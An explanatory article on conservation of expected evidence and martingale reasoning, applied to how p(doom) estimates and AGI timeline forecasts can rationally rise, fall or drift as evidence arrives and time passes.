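# Conservation of Expected Evidence and Predictable Drift in AI Risk Forecasts

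## What does conservation of expected evidence require of a forecaster?

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability theory about credences. A person's credence in a claim is their degree of belief in it, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. According to the theorem, their current credence equals the average of all the credences they might hold after learning something new, with each weighted by how likely they think they are to end up with it. A forecaster can therefore expect to change their mind, but they cannot coherently expect their credence to rise or fall on average.

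The theorem is relevant to AI because forecasters publish and revise two kinds of estimate about it. One is p(doom), a forecaster's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome (definitions and deadlines vary). The other is the AI timeline, a probability distribution over when AI will reach a specified level of capability. People often summarise a timeline by its median, the date by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level.

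The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk is a good example of a forecast that changed. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021, Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) to get roughly a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to above 10%.

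The doubling of Carlsmith's estimate in thirteen months does not by itself violate the theorem, because the theorem does not limit how far new evidence may move a forecaster. It would have been incoherent, though, for Carlsmith to hold 5% in April 2021 while expecting, on average, to hold more than 5% a year later.

### One observation

Let H be the claim and E an observation that will turn out one way or the other. If H is true, it is true together with E or true together with not-E, and never both. So

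P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E).

The conditional probability P(H|E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E). Each term on the right is therefore a product:

P(H) = P(E) P(H|E) + P(not-E) P(H|not-E).

On the left stands the forecaster's credence before looking. P(H|E) is the credence they will move to on seeing E, provided that they update by conditioning, which means adopting as their new credence in H the credence they already had in H on the supposition that E. The right-hand side is then the average of the two possible later credences, weighted by their chances, and the proof is complete. Subtracting P(H) from both sides puts the result in terms of revisions:

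P(E) [P(H|E) − P(H)] + P(not-E) [P(H|not-E) − P(H)] = 0.

Suppose a forecaster has a p(doom) of 10% for 2070 and is waiting for an audit of whether AI developers can keep control of their strongest models. The forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the audit finds serious failures, in which case they would raise their p(doom) to 16%. If the audit is clean, they must lower it to 6%, because 0.10 = 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.06. The 40% chance of a 6-point rise and the 60% chance of a 4-point fall each contribute 2.4 points to the expected change, so they cancel.

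Now suppose the same forecaster says they would stay at 10% after a clean audit. The average of the later credences becomes 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 12.4%, which does not match the 10% they hold today. At least one of the forecaster's four numbers must be wrong, but the theorem does not show which. Perhaps today's credence is too low, a clean audit should lower it, or a bad audit should not raise it.

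In a timeline forecast, the theorem applies to each probability within the distribution, such as the chance of reaching the milestone by 2035. A similar result applies to the mean date, but neither applies to the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to the year 2030 and 40% to 2060, and will learn tomorrow which is right. Their median today is 2030. Tomorrow it will be 2030 with a 60% chance and 2060 with a 40% chance, for an expected value of 2042. The forecaster should therefore expect their median to move twelve years later on average, even though they have made no mistake. Their mean is 2042 today, and its expected value tomorrow is also 2042.

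### Many observations

The argument also holds for observations with any number of outcomes, with one term in the sum for each outcome, and for a long series of observations. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* that the expected later credence is the same whether the analyst looks ahead to the next observation or to the next 100 billion.

Their example uses a trial that can succeed or fail, like a coin toss. Under the first hypothesis, the chance of success is exactly one half. Under the second, it is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. An analyst starts with a credence of 0.50 in each hypothesis and then sees five successes in a row. The credence in the second hypothesis stays at 0.50 after the first success, because both hypotheses gave it the same chance, and then rises to 0.57, 0.67, 0.76 and 0.84. A success on the sixth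 trial has a probability of about 0.80 and would raise the credence by about 0.06. A failure has a probability of about 0.20 and would lower it by about 0.24. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes again cancel.

A sequence of this kind is a martingale: a sequence of numbers whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value. Writing P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on for the credences after each observation, the condition is

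E[Pₙ₊₁ | everything known at step n] = Pₙ,

where E[ ] stands for the expected value. The condition covers a single step, but the steps chain together. At step n + 1 the forecaster will expect no net change by step n + 2, and at step n they expect none by step n + 1, so at step n they expect none by step n + 2 either.

The standard illustration of a martingale is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Jean Ville gave such sequences their name in 1939. The mathematician Joseph Doob, who developed much of the theory, later applied the same picture to learning, describing the "game man plays with nature" as fair. Pruss (2015) states in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle* that the credences of an agent who keeps updating by Bayes's rule form a martingale with respect to the incoming information.

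A martingale can move in one direction for several steps. In the coin example, the credence never fell in five observations, though the analyst made no mistakes. A run of five successes had about a one-in-ten chance at the outset.

Conservation of expected evidence requires a forecaster to expect no net change, meaning that the possible revisions, each multiplied by its probability, add up to zero. The direction of the revision can still be predictable, because a likely small change in one direction can be balanced by an unlikely large change in the other.

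### The name and the older versions

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the phrase in his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The essay opens with Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 published an attack on the courts' reasoning. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they took a good life as proof too, on the grounds that witches take care to seem virtuous. They also counted both fear and calm in prison against the accused. Each trial used only one side of these arguments, but Spee had heard enough confessions to see that the courts used both.

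Suppose an inquisitor thinks it 30% likely that a woman is a witch, and will think it 40% likely after inquiring into her life, whatever the inquiry turns up. The theorem requires the current credence to equal the expected later credence, so these numbers are inconsistent. If a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a wicked life has to be evidence against it. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can set out to gather evidence that will confirm a theory, only evidence that will test it. An AI forecaster would make the same mistake as the inquisitor by reading every accident as a sign of danger and every quiet year as a sign that the systems are hiding something.

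Yudkowsky supplied the name for a result that probability theory already contained as the law of iterated expectations. If X is any uncertain quantity and G is the information that will come in, then

E[E[X|G]] = E[X].

In words, the expected value of one's later estimate is one's present estimate. If X is 1 when H is true and 0 when H is false, the law reduces to the theorem about credences, as Huttegger (2013) shows in *In Defense of Reflection*. The law also applies to the mean of a timeline.

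Strictly, though, every term in these formulas describes the forecaster's present state of mind. P(H|E) is what they now think about H on the supposition that E. A further claim is needed to connect it with the credence they will actually hold next year, and several people arrived at one independently of AI. Spohn (2023) traces an "iteration principle" to Spohn's own work of 1978 and to a 1983 paper by the statistician Michael Goldstein, who argued that a person's present expectation should equal their expectation of their later one. The best-known version is the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. With P₀ for credences now and P₁ for credences at some later time, it reads

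P₀(H | P₁(H) = r) = r.

If a person supposes that they will later hold credence r in H, their credence in H under that supposition should be r. Weighting each possible r by its probability and adding the results shows that their present credence in H should equal their expected later credence.

Van Fraassen defended the reflection principle with a betting argument. Fuchs and Schack (2011), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, introduce the argument with an investor who buys 500 shares at $20 and sells them at $18 the next day after changing their view of the market. The investor has lost $1,000 but has done nothing irrational. However, buying at $20 would have been foolish if the investor had already been certain that $18 would seem the fair price the next day.

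The full argument replaces that certainty with a probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that next month they will give some event a credence of 10%, and yet, on the supposition that they do, they now give the event 30%. By their own lights they should be willing to make these trades:

- today, pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens, with a refund if next month's credence is not 10%;
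- today, pay $5 for a ticket worth $10 if next month's credence is 10%;
- next month, if the credence is 10%, sell for $10 a ticket worth $100 if the event happens.

The forecaster can work out today that they will lose money either way. If next month's credence is 10%, the two $100 tickets cancel out and the forecaster is down $15. If it is anything else, they get the $30 back and are down $5.

How much this proves is disputed. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) argues that the sure loss reveals only self-doubt, which is a lesser fault than incoherence and sometimes not a fault, as when a person expects to take a drug that will warp their judgment. On Briggs's account, reflection applies to a person who is certain that they will update by conditioning and that what they condition on will be true. This seems right, and it changes little for a forecaster who expects to interpret future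 evidence competently. A forecaster who claims to be exempt must admit that they expect a specific failure.

In *Temporal coherence*, Goldstein reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that people update by conditioning. Goldstein assumes only that if you know you will not prefer B to A at some later time, you should not strictly prefer B to A now. People have insights they did not plan for, so their later judgments differ from what their earlier conditional credences implied. But the premise entails that, judged in advance, these differences average out to zero. Goldstein does not call the premise a requirement of rationality, since a person may reasonably think that their later judgments will be worse than their current ones, as Doctor Jekyll may think of Mister Hyde's.

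Huttegger proves in *Superconditioning* (2024) that a shift from one credence function to a set of possible later ones can be represented as conditioning if and only if a general form of the reflection principle connects them. So if a forecaster's possible later credences do not average to the present one, no account of what they might learn can represent the change as conditioning.

### What the proof assumes

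The theorem itself is beyond dispute, but applying it to a real forecaster takes five assumptions, and each of them can fail.

- The question stays the same. H has to be one proposition throughout, with one definition and one deadline. Carlsmith's 5% was for 2070 in particular, and Carlsmith noted that a later date would raise it.
- The forecaster updates by conditioning on what they learn. They must also be learning truths, and the things they might learn must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility.
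- The forecaster loses no memories. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern derives a version of reflection for agents who have perfect recall and always know what time it is.
- The forecaster already knows what follows logically from what they believe. Otherwise P(H|E) could change between the day they work it out and the day E arrives, with no new observation in between.
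- The forecaster still exists to report. The average runs over every possible outcome, including any in which nobody is left to publish a revised number.

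## How can the direction of an update be predictable if its average is not?

Suppose a voter is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. The voter should be 99% sure that their credence is about to rise. But they have no reason to raise it in advance, because the likely rise is one percentage point, to 100%, while the unlikely fall is 99 points, to 0%. The expected change is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0. Carlsmith uses an example like this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) to correct the common belief that a rational person can never tell which way they will next change their mind.

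A skewed update is an expected revision that is probably small in one direction and occasionally large in the other. If a rise of size u has probability q, and the alternative is a fall of size d, then qu = (1 − q)d, so

d/u = q/(1 − q).

A forecaster who is 80% sure that their estimate will go up must therefore expect any fall to be four times as large as the rise. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone in 2023 thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, will be alarmingly capable. Their p(doom) would be 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, so their p(doom) today is 42%, and they expect either a rise of 8 points or a fall of 32.

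The theorem fixes only the average of later credences. According to Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, any spread of later credences that averages to the present one can result from some possible piece of evidence. For example, a forecaster at 10% might have an 80% chance of falling to 5% and a 20% chance of rising to 30%. An alarm that sounds 60% of the time when the claim is true and about 16% of the time when it is false would produce this spread. *Embedding martingale diffusions as binary posteriors in sequential inference* (2026) makes the same point about sequences of updates, showing that any martingale that stays between 0 and 1 can serve as somebody's credence over time.

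### Why the favourite usually gains

Forecasts on public platforms often move in one direction for weeks. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compared one such forecast to a stock that fell every day for twenty days and asked how suspicious people should be. Yudkowsky took steady movement as a sign of poor reasoning, but Gregory Lewis argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that good reasoning often produces it.

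Lewis asks what would happen if a forecaster at 60% learned everything. Their credence would have a 60% chance of rising to 100% and a 40% chance of falling to 0%, so a rise is more likely than a fall. Lewis expects that a smaller gain in knowledge would also be more likely to raise their credence than lower it. The forecaster reached 60% because most of what they had seen favoured the event, so they should usually expect the next consideration to favour it too.

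Lewis's example is the 2022 French presidential election. In January 2022, the forecasting platform Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election. Lewis imagines moving to 63% after a favourable consideration and to 54% after an unfavourable one. Lewis does not state how likely each is, but the theorem implies that the favourable one must have a two-in-three chance, since 2/3 × 63 + 1/3 × 54 = 60. Several favourable considerations in a row would produce a series of small rises, even if every update was correct.

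The argument holds exactly for evidence that is equally reliable in both directions. Suppose a test gives the right answer with probability a, which is more than one half, whether or not the claim is true. If the forecaster's credence is p, the chance that the test will support the claim is

pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) = ½ + ½(2p − 1)(2a − 1).

An upward update is more likely than a downward one when p is above one half, and less likely when p is below it. A forecaster with a p(doom) of 10% awaiting a test that is 80% reliable has a 74% chance of falling to about 3% and a 26% chance of rising to about 31%. With evidence of this kind, people who think catastrophe is unlikely are more likely to become less worried than more worried.

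Other kinds of evidence can reverse the lean. A forecaster at 60% could face an 80% chance of falling to 55% and a 20% chance of rising to 80%. The lean can also be too slight to notice in any single revision. Suppose a credence starts at 10% and moves up or down one point at a time, with even chances, until it reaches 0% or 100%. Nobody could predict the direction of the next step, but nine in ten such walks end at 0%. Such walks last 900 steps on average, or about seventeen years at one step a week. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that roughly this kind of movement, with one-point changes in most weeks, can be rational for someone who keeps learning about AI. Lewis's argument is therefore a better guide to where a forecast will end up than to its next revision.

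*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* applies similar reasoning to threats to human survival. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people feared that overpopulation would cause a collapse. Someone hearing the case for the first time might reasonably have thought there was a 10% chance that overpopulation was a major risk. They should then have thought it about 90% likely that understanding the issue better would reduce their worry. When a threat is hard to study, people don't gain that understanding, so the worry persists. The essay includes AI among these threats but excludes climate change because it has tested models.

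A reader of the essay objected to the starting figure. If 99% of such worries later shrink to 1%, and the remaining 1% grow to certainty, the initial credence should be 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 2%. People can use the theorem this way to help judge how worried they should be by the next concern, based on how their past worries turned out.

### More worried first, safe later

It is tempting to conclude that anyone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely should expect their credence in it to fall. There is a theorem close to this. Let P₀ be the credence in H now and P₁ the credence after some evidence. If H is true, each possible later credence r becomes r/P₀ times as likely as it was before, so high credences gain weight. The result is

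E[P₁ | H is true] = P₀ + Var(P₁)/P₀,

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread that is never negative. Credence in a true claim therefore rises on average, as Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, also show by a more general route. If there are only two hypotheses, credence in the false one must fall on average. With three or more, Hart and Rinott show, credence in a false hypothesis can rise on average before it falls.

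The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested this example to Carlsmith. Passengers on a boat heading down a river think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, they will learn this from a sign one mile ahead. If there is one, they think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them and a 90% chance that it is small and harmless. Their credence in dying is therefore 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%.

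After one mile, the passengers have a 20% chance of seeing the sign and lowering their estimate of the risk to 0%, and an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising it to 10%. The average is still 8%. The passengers expect to survive, but they also expect to become more worried first. In 100 such trips, 20 boats pass the sign, 72 go over a small waterfall and 8 go over a big one. In 72 of the 92 boats that survive, the passengers became more worried first.

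The pattern requires a danger that depends on something more likely than not, such as the waterfall's existence. News about the waterfall's existence must also arrive before much news about its size. Carlsmith describes a fitting example, in which someone thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) will probably arrive by 2070 and carries a small risk of catastrophe that will be hard to rule out beforehand. They should expect to grow more worried as AGI approaches and less worried once it has arrived safely. A commenter on the essay adds a more extreme view, on which AI will probably stagnate short of AGI but AGI would mean certain doom. Someone who held this view would raise their p(doom) each year that AI didn't stagnate.

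Early clues about the danger itself can easily undo the pattern. Suppose passengers at the one-mile point have a 50% chance of hearing a big waterfall and no chance of hearing a small one. If they see no sign and hear nothing, their credence in dying falls from 8% to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.72), or about 5%, even though a waterfall is now certain. With Grace's numbers, the rise disappears once the chance of hearing a big waterfall exceeds about 22%.

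A person who thinks AI doom is unlikely, but that they will probably become more worried, must believe that dangerous systems would give little warning. Carlsmith thinks some dangers could stay hidden until late but expects clues about others, and leaves open which evidence will come first. The order matters because even fairly unreliable warnings would make the person's estimate of doom more likely to fall than to rise.

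The reasoning in the river example also limits how large a foreseeable rise can be. If a catastrophe D can happen only if A does, then P(D) = P(A) P(D|A), and becoming certain of A multiplies the credence in D by 1/P(A). In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would be developed by 2070 and about a 5% chance of catastrophe. Certainty that the systems were coming would have raised the 5% to about 8%. The later increase to above 10% therefore needs another explanation, and Carlsmith suspects that the first number was too low.

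### How far can a credence be expected to climb?

There is a limit that needs no assumption about rivers or AI. Suppose a forecaster at P₀ thinks that, on some chosen later date, there is a probability q that their credence will be at least x times as high. Those cases alone contribute at least q × xP₀ to the average later credence. The other cases cannot contribute less than zero. Since the average must equal P₀,

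q × xP₀ ≤ P₀, and so q ≤ 1/x.

The same limit applies to the chance that the credence ever reaches xP₀. Suppose the forecaster stops revising on the first day it does. Deciding to stop requires no knowledge of the future, so each revision until then still has an expected change of zero. The stopped credence therefore still averages P₀, and the argument above applies to it. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating rare events, gives this proof in general form, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces the result to Ville's work of 1939.

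No tighter limit holds in general. In *Fluctuations of Martingales and Winning Probabilities of Game Contestants*, Aldous and Shkolnikov (2012) consider a question that eventually resolves, with information arriving so gradually that the probability never jumps. The chance that the probability climbs from p to b before hitting zero is then exactly p/b. Grace's boat also reaches the limit, since 8/10 is 80%.

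| Credence in doom now | Level reached later | Greatest chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% or higher | 50% |
| 1% | 10% or higher | 10% |
| 0.00002% | 0.2% or higher | 0.01% |
| 0.00002% | 1% or higher | 0.002% |
| 99.99% | 99% or lower | 1% |

The figure of 0.00002%, one in five million, comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. Carlsmith points out that anyone who holds it should think they have at most a one-in-50,000 chance of ever raising their estimate to even 1%. If they expect the next generation of AI to be impressive, and suspect that seeing it would move them to 1%, their current estimate is too low. Thorstad later called the figure too generous, and he doubts that estimates of AI risk make good methodological sense.

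The last row applies the limit to the chance of avoiding doom. Someone 99.99% sure of catastrophe gives survival a 0.01% chance. If their confidence in catastrophe fell to 99%, that chance would be a hundred times higher, so they should be at least 99% sure that no future evidence will ever lower their confidence that far.

These calculations work best on numbers that people have thought about. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed to give the probability that the next president will be a potato. They answer one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. The second credence is ten billion times higher, but only because the person had no real estimate to begin with.

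The limit also applies to repeated swings. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay considers someone who expects their credence to alternate between 20% and 30%. Each rise has at most a 2/3 chance, and each fall at most a 7/8 chance, because a fall from 30% to 20% raises credence in the opposite claim from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten full cycles is therefore less than half a percent. So someone who knows that their p(doom) rises and falls with their mood several times a week is not reporting a coherent credence each time.

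A single large rise is much weaker evidence of a mistake. A coherent forecaster can have up to a 50% chance of doubling their estimate, as Carlsmith did. It can be common even when the event never happens. With gradual information, a forecaster reaches level x with probability P₀/x, and from there the event fails to happen with probability 1 − x. Dividing by the overall chance that it fails to happen gives

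P(credence ever reaches x | event never happens) = [P₀/(1 − P₀)] × [(1 − x)/x].

Suppose a forecaster starts with a p(doom) of 10% and AI never causes a catastrophe. Good evidence still had a 44% chance of taking them to 20% at some point, and an 11% chance of taking them to 50%. If the evidence comes in jumps, these figures are upper limits.

The formula comes from *The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026), which tested it on the live win probabilities published by the sports network ESPN. In one 2019 basketball game, ESPN gave the Chicago Bulls a 96.9% chance of winning, and they lost. Such collapses should happen sometimes, so the paper checked whether they happened too often. It found no excess in 1,848 American football games, but 6.3% of 8,276 basketball games had a collapse of a severity expected in only 5%. Detecting this excess of about one percentage point took thousands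 of finished games, so it is hard to judge a forecaster from the path of a single p(doom).

### Which numbers should show no average change?

These results all concern probabilities. Forecasters often use other summaries, and some of those can drift on average even when none of the underlying probabilities do.

One is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which statisticians like because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Take again the forecaster at 10% who awaits an audit, with a 40% chance of moving to 16% and a 60% chance of moving to 6%. In natural logarithms, the log-odds are −2.20 now and will be either −1.66 or −2.75, for an average of −2.31. An analyst who averaged this forecaster's revisions in log-odds would find a false downward drift, even though the expected credence is still 10%. When all the possible credences lie above 50%, the false drift is upward. A commenter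 on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* derives the general formula for gradual information, in which the drift is zero only at 50%.

Median dates can mislead by much more. In the earlier example, with 60% on 2030 and 40% on 2060, the forecaster should expect their median to move twelve years later on average. With the weights reversed, the median starts at 2060 and should move twelve years earlier on average, to 2048. In both cases, the most likely outcome is that the median does not move.

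The mean date does not have this fault, though its revisions can be skewed. With 60% probability on 2030, the mean has a 60% chance of moving twelve years earlier and a 40% chance of moving eighteen years later. Lewis expects skew to be common in forecasts of quantities, because many quantities have a hard minimum and a long tail above it.

But if a forecaster gives any probability to "never", they have no mean date, because "never" is not a date that can be averaged. Taking the mean only over the cases where the event happens gives a date, but that date can still change predictably. Suppose a forecaster will learn tomorrow, with even chances, either that AGI will arrive in 2030 or that it has a 20% chance of arriving in 2060 and will otherwise never arrive. Today, their mean date, assuming AGI arrives, is 2035. Tomorrow it will be 2030 or 2060, for an average of 2045.

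The probability of arrival by a fixed date has none of these problems. It is an ordinary credence in a single claim, so it should show no expected change, whatever the shape of the timeline and however likely "never" is. Comparisons between two editions of a forecast should therefore use the probability of arrival by the same year, such as 2040. Medians give only part of this information. If a forecaster's median moves from 2040 to 2035, their probability of arrival by 2040 has risen from 50%, but how far it has risen depends on the rest of the new distribution.

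## How should an AI forecast change when nothing happens but time passes?

The probability that an event will happen by a fixed date should usually fall as time passes without the event, even though it should not change on average. Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days. Before the first roll, the probability of rolling at least one 0 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If no 0 comes up, it falls to 61% after one roll, 41% after five, 10% after nine and 0% after all ten.

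The forecaster could predict this decline and still be coherent. Before the first roll, there was a 10% chance of a rise from 65% to 100% and a 90% chance of a fall to 61%. The possible rise adds about 3.5 points to the expected change and the possible fall subtracts about 3.5, so they cancel.

Suppose the forecaster instead gives, each day, the probability of a 0 in the next ten rolls. The answer is always 65%, however many rolls have passed. This is a rolling-horizon question, whose deadline moves with the calendar, as in "within the next 20 years", while the deadline of a fixed-date question stays the same, as in "by 2050". Conservation of expected evidence applies only to the fixed-date question, because the rolling one covers a different set of rolls each day.

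### The formulas for a constant hazard

Most events can happen at any moment, and for these the counterpart of the die's one-in-ten chance is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate r is known and constant. Divide a period of L years into n short steps. The chance of getting through one step without the event is about 1 − rL/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − rL/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rL) as the steps shrink. If t is today's date, T is the deadline and h is the length of a rolling horizon, then

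fixed-date probability = 1 − exp(−r(T − t)),

rolling probability = 1 − exp(−rh).

The fixed-date probability falls to zero as t approaches T. The rolling probability does not depend on t at all.

If a major AI accident has a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the probability in 2030 of an accident by 2050 is 18%. If none happens, that probability falls to 9.5% by 2040 and 4.9% by 2045, while the probability of an accident within the next 20 years stays at 18%. In 2040, a forecaster who still gives an 18% probability of an accident by 2050 has therefore become more worried, because they must have doubled the hazard rate to get the same probability in half the time.

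There is also a rule that works whether or not the hazard is constant. Suppose a forecaster gave the event a probability p by the deadline, and q of that probability was for a period that has now passed without the event. If they learned nothing else, their new probability is

(p − q)/(1 − q).

Carlsmith suggests that a sceptic about AI risk should breathe easier with every moment that superintelligent machines fail to appear. The rule shows how much easier. Someone who gave catastrophe no chance before 2030 has q = 0 for the years until then, and should take no comfort from the mere fact that those years were quiet. (Extinction adds a complication, since nobody would be left to report the jump to 100%.)

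### Unknown and changing hazards

Nobody knows the hazard rate for AI, so a year without the event is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of an event is either 10% or 1%, and gives each an even chance. Their rolling forecast for the next ten years is 37%. A decade without the event is much more likely if the yearly chance is 1%, so after such a decade their credence in the 10% figure falls from 50% to 28%, and their rolling forecast falls to 25%. After a second decade without the event, the forecast falls to 17%.

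A hazard can also grow, as it might if AI systems become more capable every year. The fixed-date formula then becomes 1 − exp(−A), where A is the area under the hazard curve between today and the deadline. Suppose the yearly chance is 1% in the first year, 2% in the second, and so on. The rolling forecast for the next ten years starts at 43% and reaches 82% after a decade without the event, because the later decade is more dangerous. Over that same first decade, the forecast that the event happens by the end of year 20 falls from 90% to 82%.

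| Yearly chance of the event | By year 20: at the start | By year 20: after 10 quiet years | Next 10 years: at the start | Next 10 years: after 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, known | 88% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 10% or 1%, unknown which | 53% | 25% | 37% | 25% |
| 1%, rising by a point a year | 90% | 82% | 43% | 82% |

The fixed-date forecast falls in every row, while the rolling forecast can stay level, fall or rise. So a forecaster's p(doom) "within the next ten years" may rise simply because they always expected the danger to come later.

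### A danger that has not started yet

Worry about a danger that has not yet begun can rise before it falls, as in Grace's river example. In another of Grace's examples, which Carlsmith also reports, someone plans a long drive at 3 pm, with a 10% chance that the trip will fall through. Suppose the drive takes four hours and carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident. In the morning, the chance of an accident that day is 0.9 in 1,000. It rises to 1 in 1,000 as 3 pm approaches and nobody cancels. It then falls with the time left on the road, to about half that by 5 pm and to zero by 7 pm.

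An AI forecast can follow the same path. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2036 unless progress stalls first, and gives a stall a 30% chance. They think AGI would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over its first ten years. Their p(doom) at the end of 2026 is 7%. If progress does not stall, their p(doom) rises to 10% by 2036. If no catastrophe follows, it falls to about 5% by 2041 and to zero by 2046.

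The rise depends on AGI being expected around a particular time. Suppose instead that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and that the forecaster counts only catastrophes from AGI that arrives by 2070. Their p(doom) at the end of 2026 is then 9.0%. Ten years without AGI lower it to 8.3%, and twenty lower it to 7.1%. It rises to 10% only if AGI arrives.

"Nothing happened" therefore means in the first case that nobody cancelled the trip, which makes the danger more likely, and in the second that the trip did not begin, which leaves less time for it. Most years of AI progress have some of both, since the field does not stall and AGI does not arrive. To know which way a quiet year should move their p(doom), a forecaster has to decide how much of their uncertainty is about whether AGI is coming and how much is about when.

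### When a predicted date slips

A forecaster's mean date for AGI can move back by a year every year without the forecaster making a mistake, because a constant hazard has this effect. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is 20 years. After a year without AGI, the average wait is still 20 years, so the mean date has moved back by one year. The forecaster should have expected this with 95% probability. There was also a 5% chance that AGI would arrive that year, 19 years ahead of the mean date. Since 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19, the expected change in the mean date was zero.

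Uncertainty about the hazard rate can make the median date slip faster. Suppose a forecaster's credence over possible hazard rates follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5% a year. The chance of no AGI within t years is then 20/(20 + t), so the median wait is 20 years. After t years without AGI, the median remaining wait is 20 + t years. A forecaster who started in 2030 would have a median of 2050, and in 2040, if AGI had not arrived, a median of 2070. Under the rising hazard in the table, ten years without AGI move the median only from year 12 to year 15.

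If a forecaster gave probability q to a general AI system arriving in a period that has since passed without one, their new median is the date by which they originally gave arrival a probability of (1 + q)/2. In 2026, Metaculus displayed a median of November 2030 for the first such system, with a 25% chance of arrival by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. If November 2030 comes without one, q is 50%, so the new median is the old 75% date, October 2036. The median would move almost six years later even if the system's absence were the only new evidence.

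A forecaster can legitimately move their predicted date later as time passes if their earlier distribution implied that shift. Any further delay is an error unless other evidence supports it. Suppose someone says that AGI is 20 years away and certainly will not come in the next 15. Five years without AGI give this person no new evidence, because they were already certain of that outcome, so they should keep the same date and now say 15 years. If they still say 20, they must have learned something else discouraging or be repeating the number out of habit. Someone who assumes a constant hazard could give the same 20-year median, but their forecast for the next year would differ. They would have to give AGI about a 3.4% chance in that year, while the first person would give it zero.

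Time passing without any events can never move a forecast date earlier. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the main cause was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research. Even in the fastest of their model's August forecasts, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance.

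People have long suspected that AI forecasters merely repeat a habit. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, the economist Herbert Simon expected in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each prediction to a single date, and 34 of these dates were 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They discuss one possible explanation, that such a date makes a predictor's work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their career.

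Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, but this finding, which the Google DeepMind paper repeats, came from a misread spreadsheet column. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Predictions still clustered in Armstrong's new analysis, where 36% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, though the share ranged from 54% among AGI researchers to 13% among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

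AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found a correlation of 0.13 between the date of a prediction and the number of years it gave until AI would arrive, so later predictors tended to give slightly longer waits. If predictors had kept pointing to the same date, the waits would have become shorter. Most of the predictions came from the last decade or two of the data, however, so this is weak evidence about the long run.

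The predictors may still have been right to keep saying "twenty years". With a constant hazard and a median wait of 20 years, there is a one-in-eight chance of 60 years without AI. Most people in the dataset also made only one prediction, so it contains few revisions. Still, there is reason to doubt that the predictors learned much from the decades without AI. If they were unsure of the hazard rate, those decades should have led them to predict considerably longer waits, unless progress in AI was encouraging enough to offset this.

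### How to compare two forecasts

Before treating the difference between two published numbers as a change of mind or a disagreement, a reader should check four things.

- Do they have the same deadline? A 10% chance "within 20 years" meant "by 2036" in 2016 and means "by 2046" in 2026. For predicted dates, the equivalent check is whether both are medians. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and later added a note that this had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later.
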